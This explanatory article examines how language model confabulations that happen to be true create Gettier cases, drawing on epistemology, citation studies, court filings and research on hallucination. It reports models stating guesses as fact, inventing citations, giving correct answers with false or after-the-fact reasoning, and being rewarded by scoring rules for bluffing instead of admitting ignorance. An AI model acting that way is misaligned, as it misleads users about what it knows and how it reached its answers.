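# Gettier cases produced by language model confabulation

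## What a Gettier case is and when a chatbot can produce one

In a Gettier case, a person believes something true and has good reason to believe it, but seems not to know it because the belief is true by luck. Such cases are named after the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who used two of them to challenge the usual definition of knowledge in a three-page paper in 1963. Philosophers have argued about them ever since, mostly using invented stories about cars, clocks and barns. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce less contrived examples. A model sometimes makes up an answer that happens to be correct, and a person who reads it may come away with a true belief that few people would call knowledge.

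### Gettier's Ford and Russell's clock

On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, so a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) attributes versions of this analysis to Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and perhaps to Plato. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Engel's *Epistemic Luck*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a card player who decides, on no evidence, that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. The player is right, but had a 1 in 32 chance of being right and did not know what the card was. The traditional analysis explains this by the belief's lack of justification.

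Gettier objected that a belief can still be true by luck even when its justification is good. He relied on two assumptions that are hard to reject. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one claim, sees that it entails another, and accepts the other for that reason, then the person is justified in believing the other too.

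In the better known of his two cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered Smith a ride in a Ford. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is. He picks three place names at random and uses each to complete the sentence "Either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in ...", with Boston in the first, Barcelona in the second, and Brest-Litovsk in the third. An either-or sentence is true if at least one half of it is true, so all three follow from the claim that Jones owns a Ford. Smith sees this and accepts all three.

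But Jones does not own a Ford; the car is a rental. And Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The Barcelona sentence is therefore true, Smith believes it, and his belief is justified because he deduced it from something well supported. Yet he doesn't know it. All his evidence was about the Ford, and the sentence is true only because of where Brown is.

Bertrand Russell had told a simpler story years earlier, and it is closer to consulting a chatbot because the person in it just reads an answer off a device. Someone looks at a stopped clock at a moment when its hands happen to be right, and so forms a true belief about the time. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell's version is not strictly a Gettier case. Russell wanted to show only that true belief falls short of knowledge, so he did not try to show that the person was justified in relying on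 the clock, and a critic could say that the person never checked it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that a little more detail fills this gap. Griffin gives an example in which the clock has just come back from a repairer, who gave an assurance that it was in perfect working condition. The person then has a justified true belief but not knowledge.

### Zagzebski's recipe

Some philosophers responded to Gettier by looking for a definition of knowledge that his two cases would not refute. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that most such repairs would fail, and gave a procedure for producing a new counterexample to each. The procedure starts with a false belief whose justification is strong enough for knowledge. With justification that strong, the belief must be false through bad luck. The procedure then adds a second piece of luck, independent of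 the justification, that makes the belief true. The belief is now true and as well justified as before, but the person still does not know it.

Her own example is of Mary, who looks into a dim living room from fifteen feet away, sees a man in her husband's usual chair, and believes that her husband is in the living room. Mary has identified him this way many times and is nearly always right. This time the man is her husband's brother, whom she had strong reason to think was in Australia, so her belief is justified but false. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where Mary can't see him, her belief is true, even though Mary, her eyesight and the light are the same.

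The recipe starts from a justified false belief, so it works wherever justification makes truth likely without guaranteeing it. A philosopher can block it by requiring justification that guarantees truth. But *Epistemic Luck* notes that almost nobody would then know anything about the world, since ordinary evidence never guarantees what it supports.

The recipe is easy to apply to a chatbot. Suppose a user has asked a chatbot dozens of questions about local history, checked many of the answers against the city archive, and found them right. The user now asks what year a small footbridge opened. The model retains nothing about this bridge from its training and has no document to consult. It produces "1931" because a year around then fits the sentence. If the bridge opened in 1954, the user has a justified false belief and is unlucky in the way Mary was, because a source with a good record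 has failed. If the bridge instead opened in 1931, the user has the same reasons and the model has gone through the same steps, but the belief is true.

### Confabulation that comes out true

The footbridge story depends on the idea that a claim invented by a model can be true. The usual word for such inventions, "hallucinations", obscures this because people tend to use it to mean errors. Šekrst (2024), in *Chinese Chat Room*, first defines hallucinations as responses that contain false or misleading information presented as fact. But she then adopts from earlier research a type of hallucination in which the source material neither supports nor contradicts the output. Her example is a system's claim that Leonardo da Vinci really liked long walks. She remarks that this might well be true, so her example falls outside her opening definition.

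Confabulation is output that a model produces as plausible text without support from a source, a memory or a valid inference, and it may be false or true. "Memory" here means whatever the model has retained from training. Pritchard (2026) brings out an advantage of the term over "hallucination" in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. Someone who hallucinates is taken in by what they seem to see, whereas a chatbot usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. The model doesn't seem to be lying either, since a liar would be more likely to stand by the story.

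Researchers on automatic summarisation drew the same distinction between support and truth well before chatbots were common. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez and colleagues (2020) reported that their field had no consensus on whether a summary may contain correct facts that are missing from the document, and argued that it may if they improve the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) counted such facts in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers from 800 news summaries written by the language model BART. They checked whether a reader could infer each item from the article and, if not, whether outside sources such as Wikipedia confirmed it. The article supported 1,921 items. Another 441 were unsupported but correct, 421 were unsupported and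 marked incorrect, and the remaining 55 misused something in the article. Slightly more than half of the 862 unsupported items were therefore correct. The true share may be higher, because the annotators marked an item incorrect when they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it.

These figures are old and describe a system far weaker than a present-day chatbot. They also don't measure how often a model is right by luck. In one of the BART summaries, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the model supplied "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Nothing in the article supported the first name or the title, but the model had very probably retained both from its training, which makes this a case of memory rather than confabulation in the sense just defined. Cao and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an item correlated with the item's correctness,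 as one would expect if many of the correct additions came from retained knowledge. The study does show, with real outputs, that being unsupported by the source and being false are different properties, and that neither implies the other.

In August 2026, Pritchard still described current systems as prone to fabricating information, including nonexistent sources, though he also considered them generally reliable.

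In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare the propositions that a reader would take from a model's answer to a given question with those that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable human-written content. They define a hallucination as a proposition that is in the first set but not the second, whether or not it is true of the actual world. They explain in a footnote that they mean "unwarranted" and not simply "untrue" statements, so a hallucination may still be true by accident.

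The two halves of this account imply different conclusions about the footbridge. If the city archive records that the bridge opened in 1931, then "opened in 1931" belongs to the human set, and the model did not hallucinate under the comparison of sets. Under the footnote, it did, because the evidence available to the model did not justify the date. The comparison misses confabulations that happen to be true because it covers only the model's answer, so a definition that includes them must cover how the model arrived at that answer.

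### The user and the model

Both the user who believes the output and the model might be said to know, or not know, when the bridge opened. Discussions of chatbots and Gettier cases often don't distinguish between the two, but the results differ a good deal depending on which is meant.

Whether a language model has beliefs at all is disputed. Some researchers proceed as though it could. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests models against the conditions of justified true belief, using a model's confidence and the evidence supplied to it as proxies for belief and justification, respectively. Confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence was relevant to the question and fell when it was irrelevant, while conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses. Pritchard holds that current models understand nothing and so believe nothing. The dispute does not have to be settled here, because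 one can ask whether a model's answer was correct by luck without deciding whether the model believed it.

Distinguishing the user from the model makes it easy to find cases where only one of them is lucky. Suppose the model confabulates "1931" as before, but the user checks the city archive before believing it and finds the opening recorded there. The model's answer was right by accident, but the user's belief rests on the archive and is as good as any other belief based on one. Pritchard's view allows for this, since he holds that trusting a chatbot does not give a user knowledge, but that a user who adds independent support can come to know things with its help.

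The reverse also happens, when the model's answer is not accidental but the user's belief is true by luck. Suppose a user means to ask when the South Footbridge opened but types "North Footbridge" and doesn't notice. The model finds the archive's record and correctly reports that the North Footbridge opened in 1931. The user comes to believe that the South Footbridge opened in 1931, which is true only because both bridges happened to open that year.

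A human example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey supports the same conclusion. A schoolteacher who is privately a creationist teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. She does not believe what she says, so on the traditional analysis she does not know it. Pritchard, who discusses the case in connection with trust, thinks she is not a trustworthy informant but grants that her pupils can and should rely on the information. If that is right, whether a hearer knows something does not depend only on whether the speaker knows it, so even a proof that models know nothing would leave open what their users know.

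### When the user is justified

A user is in a Gettier case in the strict sense only if their belief is justified well enough that it would have been knowledge had nothing gone wrong. That justification depends on the user, so it is not enough that a model invents a claim that happens to be true.

The user with the long record of checked answers meets the justification condition about as well as anyone who relies on a reference work. A second user gets the same output and believes "1931" despite having seen this chatbot invent opening dates for three other bridges and having no other information. This user has a true belief without adequate justification, so the traditional analysis already denies that it is knowledge, as it does for the card player's belief about the jack of hearts and for Russell's clock without the repairer.

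Most real users fall somewhere in between. They know in a general way that chatbots make things up, much as they know that newspapers print mistakes, and this doesn't usually make it unreasonable to believe what they read. How far it weakens their justification depends on how often the model invents things, on what subjects, and how much of this the user knows. When a person volunteers an exact date, that is some evidence that they have seen it somewhere, because people without a source tend to say "the thirties, I think". A user may reasonably treat a chatbot's exact date the same way, unless they have learned that a model can produce one from nothing. No philosopher has specified exactly how much justification is enough, so for some users it will be unclear whether they are in a Gettier case or have in effect made a lucky guess by relying on the model.

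Popular writing tends to skip this condition. In VentureBeat's *Why AI is a know it all know nothing*, the philosophers Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman argue that language models produce Gettier cases whenever they produce accurate statements. They borrow an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find real water under a rock. The model's assertion is the mirage, and the water is the supporting evidence that went unused in the training data. The comparison suits a confabulated answer. But Kallay and Gehrman also hold that a model's explanation of its own output is no justification, and a true statement without justification is not a Gettier case. The justification could instead be the user's, since the user may have decent reasons for relying on the model even if the model has none for its answer. But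 then the claim covers only accurate outputs believed by users who have such reasons. The claim is also too broad because it treats an answer that a model copies correctly from a document it was given as no better connected to the truth than an invented one.

The account so far assumes that justification depends on the user's reasons. Many philosophers instead accept reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. Šekrst concludes that language models can count as generally reliable if they use techniques against hallucination, such as looking facts up in an outside source. Her figure of 97.5 percent factual consistency is for GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, and she treats it only as a sample measurement. Even Pritchard, who argues against trusting current models,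 concedes that they are generally reliable. On the reliabilist view, a user with no thought-out reasons may still be justified in believing the chatbot, and so may be in a Gettier case when a confabulated answer happens to be true.

For a reliabilist, whether this is a Gettier case depends on how the process that produced the belief is described. "Believing what this chatbot says" may be a reliable process, in which case the user has a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. But the user is also "believing what this chatbot says about the opening dates of minor footbridges", which may be a very unreliable process, and under that description the belief was never justified. Zagzebski's recipe has a related restriction, since the falsehood it starts from has to come from luck and not from a regular feature of the situation. If a model invents a date every time someone asks about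 a minor bridge, the failure is bad luck only relative to the user's evidence. A philosopher who ties justification to the user's reasons can accept the case as it stands, without first choosing a description of the process.

### Veritic, intervening and environmental luck

Luck in coming to believe something doesn't always threaten knowledge. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to get that evidence, but given the evidence, the belief isn't true by luck, and the teller knows who the robber is. *Epistemic Luck* calls this evidential luck and contrasts it with veritic luck, which is luck in a belief's being true, given how the person formed it. The card player's belief about the jack of hearts is an example of veritic luck but not a Gettier case, since the player had no justification for it, so veritic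 luck covers more than Gettier cases.

Pritchard's *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) uses an archer to distinguish two kinds of luck in skilled performance, and the distinction also applies to belief. With intervening luck, something breaks the link between the archer's skill and the result, but a coincidence restores the result, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. With environmental luck, the link stays intact, but the archer could easily have failed in those surroundings. In Pritchard's example, the archer hits the chosen target by skill alone, unaware that a force field protects every other target on the range. Pritchard counts only the second hit as a genuine achievement.

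Intervening luck breaks the link between a person's grounds for a belief and its truth. Gettier's Ford case has this structure, and so does the confabulated footbridge date. The user's grounds were that a source with a good record had reported the date, but the model made it up, and it was correct by coincidence. In a case of environmental luck, the model would have a record of this footbridge and report its date correctly, but would have invented a date for nearly any other bridge in the city. The stock example is a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, treats both as kinds of veritic luck, with intervening luck typical of Gettier cases and environmental luck more controversial, and argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge in the way that intervening luck does.

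## Three ways for a model to be right by accident

The confabulated footbridge date was a guess that happened to be right. A model can also be right by accident when it cites a source or works through a problem, and philosophers' accounts of Gettier cases differ on how to judge these. Three cases are enough to show the disagreements. In the reference case, a model invents a citation that happens to match a real work. In the derivation case, a model gives a correct answer with reasoning that is wrong or that did not produce the answer. In the guess case, a model states a guess as fact, and the guess happens to be true.

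In all three cases, the user has a long record of checked answers and no sign that this one is different, so the user's belief is justified.

### An invented citation that matches a real work

Suppose a user asks for a study showing that footbridges reduce injuries to pedestrians. The model has retained nothing about such a study and has no search tool. It combines a common surname, a plausible year and a typical title into "Marsh (1998), Footbridges and Pedestrian Injuries". The user comes to believe that Marsh published a paper with this title in 1998. Someone named Marsh did, in a small journal that the model's training text never included. The belief is true, but Marsh's paper had no influence on the output.

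A user who asked for evidence will usually also believe that the paper supports the claim. That belief can be false even though the paper exists, for example if Marsh found that injuries stayed the same because people kept crossing at street level. If Marsh did find fewer injuries, both beliefs are true, but only through further luck, since the invented title fits either result. Unless stated otherwise, the reference case concerns only the belief that the paper exists.

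The word "exists" also needs care, because parts of a citation can match different things. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations in papers at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. One of them has an identifier that leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. That paper exists, but it isn't the work the citation describes. In the Marsh example, the title, author and year all match a single work.

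Complete invention seems common among the bad citations that people have caught. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test for citation-checking software, sorted 72 real-world examples from three earlier investigations. Forty were coherent but entirely fictional references, five had a title close to a real one, and three had the wrong authors. Any of the forty would have been a reference case if a matching work had existed.

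But such a collection could not include a lucky invention, because investigators identify invented citations by searching for the work and failing to find it. *CiteAudit* (2026) includes this test in its definition, which covers titles that a model generates to suit a research area "without grounding in any real work" and counts such a citation as hallucinated if no matching title appears in authoritative databases. A search would find Marsh's paper, so the citation would pass. These collections therefore can't show how often the reference case occurs. It must be rare for a full citation, since every detail has to match, and less rare for a loose reference such as "Marsh's work on footbridges in the 1990s".

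### Citations rebuilt from partial memory

The model in the Marsh example retained nothing about the paper, but real models often retain something. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for references in computer science. The model reproduced the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word, and invented more among papers with fewer. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) treats accurate recall and fabrication as opposite outcomes of one learning process, depending on how often a record appears in the training text.

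If that is right, there should be many citations in between, where the model retains part of a record and fills in the rest. Some reported errors fit this pattern. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes "title drift", in which a generated title is a near-paraphrase of a real one, and "author bricolage", in which real-sounding surnames from a field appear together in a combination that no paper has. Both terms describe failures, but the same process could also produce a correct citation.

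Suppose the model has retained Marsh's name and the exact title but not the year, and that five years in the late 1990s are about equally plausible. It has a one in five chance of producing the right citation. If it has retained only that a person named Marsh worked on footbridges, its chance is far smaller, because it must also guess the title. If it has retained the whole record, it produces the correct citation from memory and there is no reference case. The amount of luck therefore varies, and the user can't tell how much was involved because the citation looks complete every time. Partial memory also makes the user's belief harder to judge, because the part about Marsh writing on footbridges may rest on something the model learned from Marsh's work, while the date of 1998 rests on a guess.

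### A real article under a false title

A court record from May 2025 documents a different mixture of true and false details. Concord Music Group and other publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's expert witness, Ms. Chen, proposed a sample that allowed a 25% margin of error and cited an article in the journal *The American Statistician*. The publishers' lawyers told the court that no such article existed.

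The *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), by one of Anthropic's lawyers, explains how the error happened. A colleague had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude's citation had the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The real article is *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. The lawyers who checked the footnote clicked the link, read the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but didn't notice that the title was wrong.

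A reader who trusted this footnote would have formed some false beliefs and some true ones. No article has that title and those authors, but *The American Statistician* did publish an article at that link. Claude got the link right by repeating what the lawyer had supplied, not by luck. In the reference case, the details that the model invents turn out to be correct. Here the invented details were wrong and the correct ones had a source, so the incident is not a reference case.

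The dispute then moved from whether the article existed to whether it supported the claim. Dukanovic pointed out that McGrath and Burke recommend margins between 10% and 50%, a range that includes 25%. Concord Music Group objected in *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that the article does not propose 25%, which Anthropic had described to the court as "widely accepted for extremely rare events". Both sides described the article correctly. It supports the claim that 25% is an acceptable margin, but doesn't show that this margin is widely accepted. Whether a paper supports a claim can therefore depend on small differences in the claim's wording.

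In *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She thought the problem less grave than it had first appeared, because the article existed and a person had found it. She struck the paragraph that relied on it from the expert's declaration and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole document.

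A claim can also be true when its citation is worthless. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case, an expert submitted a declaration that cited two nonexistent articles. The court excluded the declaration and held that the fake citations destroyed the expert's credibility even if the statements they accompanied were accurate. A reader of that declaration could have learned something true about the subject while wrongly believing that the cited articles existed.

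### An invention that later became real

Soundslice makes software that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. In 2025 its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. The software had never been able to read this notation. Adrian Holovaty, who runs the company, was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played (Holovaty, 2025, *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*). So many new users arrived expecting the feature that the company built it.

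Suppose one user read ChatGPT's advice a week before the feature came out and another read the same words a week after. Only the second user's belief was true, though nothing in the model had changed. As in the Marsh example, the model had no source for what it produced. But the invented citation matched Marsh's paper by coincidence, while ChatGPT's report helped to bring about the Soundslice feature it described. This reverses the usual order when a person learns something, in which the fact helps to explain the report.

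The second user is harder to call merely lucky, because the false advice led to the change that made it true. For anyone relying on ChatGPT for information, it was still an accident, because the company could just as well have posted a disclaimer, which Holovaty says it considered. Once descriptions of the new feature enter a model's training text, or a search tool retrieves them, a chatbot can base the same advice on those descriptions. An invented citation could also become true and later have a source, if its title circulated widely enough for someone to write the paper.

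### Cancelling the sixes

Suppose the user now asks the chatbot to simplify the fraction 16/64. It outputs 1/4, with the explanation that the 6 on the top cancels the 6 on the bottom. The user believes that 16/64 equals 1/4, which is true because 64 is four times 16. But the reasoning is wrong, because only a number that multiplies both the top and the bottom can be cancelled, and these sixes are digits. The 6 in 16 stands for six, and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty.

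The case needs a user who skips the explanation or misses the error in it, since anyone who notices the error has a reason to distrust the answer. Such users are easy to imagine. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once simplified 16/64 this way in front of a class of engineering students. Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half. Some of the students may have noticed the error and kept quiet, but others presumably accepted a correct answer from a lecturer they had good reason to trust.

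A little algebra gives the odds of the trick working. Take fractions in which the top number has the digits a and b, and the bottom number has the digits b and c. Their values are 10a + b and 10b + c. Striking out the two b's gives the right answer only if

(10a + b) / (10b + c) = a / c.

Multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into

c = 10ab / (9a + b).

With a = 1 and b = 6, the right-hand side is 60/15 = 4, so the trick works for 16/64 and no other fraction that begins 16/6. For 16/65, it gives 1/5, or 0.2, but the true value is about 0.246.

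If all three digits run from 1 to 9, and a is smaller than b so that the fraction is less than 1, there are 36 ways to choose a and b and nine ways to choose c, which gives 324 fractions. The formula gives a whole number for c in only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the same four as the only such proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators. A model that simplified all 324 fractions by striking out the shared digit would therefore be wrong on nearly 99% of them.

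The luck in this case is that the method gave the right answer, since 16/64 necessarily equals 1/4. By contrast, Brown might not have been in Barcelona, and Marsh might never have written the paper.

### Wrong reasoning that did not produce the answer

So far the example assumes that the model got 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. But 16/64 = 1/4 is familiar arithmetic, and a model might have remembered it from training, or worked it out correctly internally, and then written a bad explanation for it. The text would be the same either way, but the user could tell the difference by asking about 16/65. A model that cancels digits would answer 1/5, while one that reached 1/4 another way could correctly reply that 16/65 doesn't simplify.

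In the derivation case, the answer was right by accident if cancelling produced it. If the model had retained the answer, it was no more accidental than any other remembered fact, and the user received a sound answer with a false account of where it came from. Researchers can create this second version on purpose. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instructed models to answer a question correctly and then present an incorrect explanation as if it were right, to test whether models could detect the mismatch.

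Without such an instruction, it is harder to tell which version is present. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers with unsound working, mainly from a small model trained on mathematics problems. Human annotators sorted 131 instances into six types. They classed 22 as numerical coincidence, which the paper illustrates with cancelling the sixes in 16/64. They classed another 21 as "miracle steps", in which the correct result appears after steps that don't lead to it.

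In one example, a problem asks for every pair of functions that satisfies a complicated equation. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks the equation only for the number 1, and declares the problem solved. The written steps don't explain why it tried that pair.

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could have got such answers some other way by making it give a final answer with no working and keeping its 64 most probable candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of those on which its working was unsound in other ways. Many of the problems came from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The researchers infer that the model had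 probably memorised some of the answers, or at least could reach them without the written steps.

This is suggestive, but appearing somewhere in a list of 64 is a weak test of memory, and Mang and colleagues accept that they found only a correlation. The 63% figure is also high. Some of the answers that annotators attributed to coincidence may have come from memory too, in which case the luck did not come from the arithmetic in the written solution.

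Many of the 131 instances also involve less luck than the example with the sixes. A solution might divide by x without checking that x isn't zero, when x is 2. Another might find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the size of x. A teacher would take off a mark for either, but most of the reasoning is sound and leads to the answer. The derivation case requires either that the faulty step produce the correct answer or that the written reasoning contribute nothing to it.

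Stronger models made the same kinds of error in 2025. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only with unsound reasoning, and gave them to other systems. They judged that 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 were right for bad reasons, as were 12 of 25 from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. These rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary questions because of how the questions were selected, and both models have since been replaced. Part of the cause was training that rewarded correct final answers however the model had reached them. When the researchers trained the small model with rewards for sound reasoning, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50.

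### An unknown birthday

In the guess case, the model gives neither a citation nor an explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

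To turn this into a guess case, suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone born on 15 June. The model has retained nothing about the date but answers "15 June", and the user believes it. The user's belief is true because the model's guess happened to match the actual date.

As with citations, the model may have partial information. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with the more honest "Sometime in autumn". A model that had retained the season but not the day would have about a 1 in 91 chance of naming the right date, compared with 1 in 365 for a model with no information. In both cases, the model gives a more specific date than its retained information supports.

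Models produce such dates partly because of how they learn. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, but birthdays follow no pattern that would let it predict one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues analysed a simplified setting in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random. They proved that if a model's probabilities match those of its training text, its error rate will be at least roughly the proportion of training facts that appear exactly once. Alan Turing had found that the share of a sample consisting of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of later birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It will get nearly all of these wrong, but a random guess among 365 dates is right one time in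 365, so about one in 1,825 of all its birthday answers would be right by luck.

A model could still avoid guessing despite this result. If it replied "I don't know" to everything, it would make no errors, though its probabilities would no longer match the training text. The result also doesn't explain invented references well, because most publications appear more than once, on their authors' web pages and in other papers' citations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less reliably than a database does.

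### Why scoring rewards a guess

Later stages of training are supposed to stop models from stating guesses as facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025 scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to compare and select models, so a model that guesses has an advantage over an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

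OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, uses a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Without a penalty for errors, the expected score for guessing is

(1/365 × 1) + (364/365 × 0) = 1/365, or about 0.003 points.

Answering "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is slightly better. Over 365 questions about birthdays, a model that always guesses will on average gain one point and give users 364 false birthdays, which don't lower its score.

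Now suppose that a wrong answer loses one point. The expected score for guessing becomes

(1/365 × 1) − (364/365 × 1) = −363/365, or about −0.995 points.

The same 365 guesses would now lose 363 points, so "I don't know" is a much better answer. For a guess this unlikely to be right, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes "I don't know" the better choice. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the penalty for an error is L, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points, and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

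OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the two scoring rules to OpenAI's figures.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
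| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

Under the usual rule, o4-mini is slightly ahead. It answered almost every question and was wrong three times as often as it was right. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the totals can't show how many, because the test marks both remembered answers and lucky guesses as correct.

An experiment in the 2026 paper comes a little closer to separating them. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, independently. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4, and from 37% to 34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A second attempt would tend to contradict a lucky guess.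 But the lost answers need not all have been guesses, since a model may recall a fact on one attempt and miss it on the next, or misjudge whether two answers agree.

All four models now have successors, and error rates on tests like this have fallen a good deal. But the argument about scoring still applies to new models as long as there are questions whose answers they can neither recall nor look up, such as the date of someone's unlisted birthday.

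### The same lucky date every time

Anyone who asked DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday more than once would have had reason to doubt its answers, because it gave three different dates. But guesses don't always vary. A model computes a probability for each possible continuation of a text, and a chatbot that always picks the most probable one will give the same reply to the same question every time. Suppose such a chatbot answers "1 January" whenever the model has no record of a person's birthday, perhaps because that date is a common default in forms and databases. If a user asks about such a person who happens to have been born on 1 January, the answer will be correct however many times the user asks.

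The model has no more information about this person than DeepSeek-V3 had about Kalai. A model whose guesses vary evenly over the year is right on about one attempt in 365 for any given person. The model that always answers "1 January" is instead right on every attempt, but only for the roughly one person in 365 born on that date.

A model repeating an answer is poor evidence that the answer has a source. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though there is only one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage, and repeated each question in five rounds. The passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%. Different types of reasoning model lost about the same amount of accuracy, but they differed in how consistently they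 gave the same answer with the passage present, so a model could become both less accurate and more consistent.

A user who repeatedly asks for the same person's birthday might reasonably grow more confident with each identical reply. To discover that the answer is a guess, the user would have to ask about other people with unlisted birthdays and notice that the reply is always New Year's Day.

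## The view that the belief rests on something false

In Gettier's Ford case, Smith deduces a true either-or sentence from his false belief that Jones owns a Ford. In a 1963 reply to Gettier, Michael Clark thought Smith lacks knowledge because he reasons from a false belief. He proposed that a belief is not knowledge if any of the grounds for it are false.

That condition is too strict. *Epistemic Luck* changes the story so that Smith is drinking espresso with Brown in a café in Barcelona. Smith still believes that Jones owns a Ford, and still counts this as a reason to accept the either-or sentence. But he can also see Brown, which is reason enough, so he surely knows that the sentence is true. A falsehood seems to matter only when the justification would fail without it. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, states the improved condition as the principle that nobody gains knowledge from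 reasoning that essentially involves a false conclusion, either at the end or along the way.

The same distinction between essential and inessential falsehoods applies to chatbots. A user who has read "1931" on a plaque at the footbridge knows when it opened, even if a chatbot also made up the same date.

### A premise that nobody states

Smith deliberately deduces one claim from another, but a user who asks when a footbridge opened usually just reads "1931" and believes it. It isn't obvious that the user reasons from any premise, let alone a false one. The user could cite only that the chatbot's earlier answers were right and that it has now given this date, and both are true.

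Brian Skyrms described a Gettier case with the same feature. Pete is about to strike a match of a brand that has always lit before, so he believes this one will light. The match is defective, and striking can't make it hot enough, but a burst of radiation from the sun ignites it at that moment. Pete's belief is true and so is all his evidence, yet he doesn't know the match will light.

Harman answers that Pete's reasoning includes a step he wouldn't think to mention. On Harman's theory, people reach conclusions that go beyond their evidence by inferring explanations. Pete infers that the match will light *because* matches of this brand generally light when struck. That is false, since the radiation lights it. Harman gives a more ordinary example, in which a doctor predicts that someone will get measles. Doctors have usually been right about this, and a listener infers that they were right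 because they can read the symptoms, and that this doctor will be right for the same reason.

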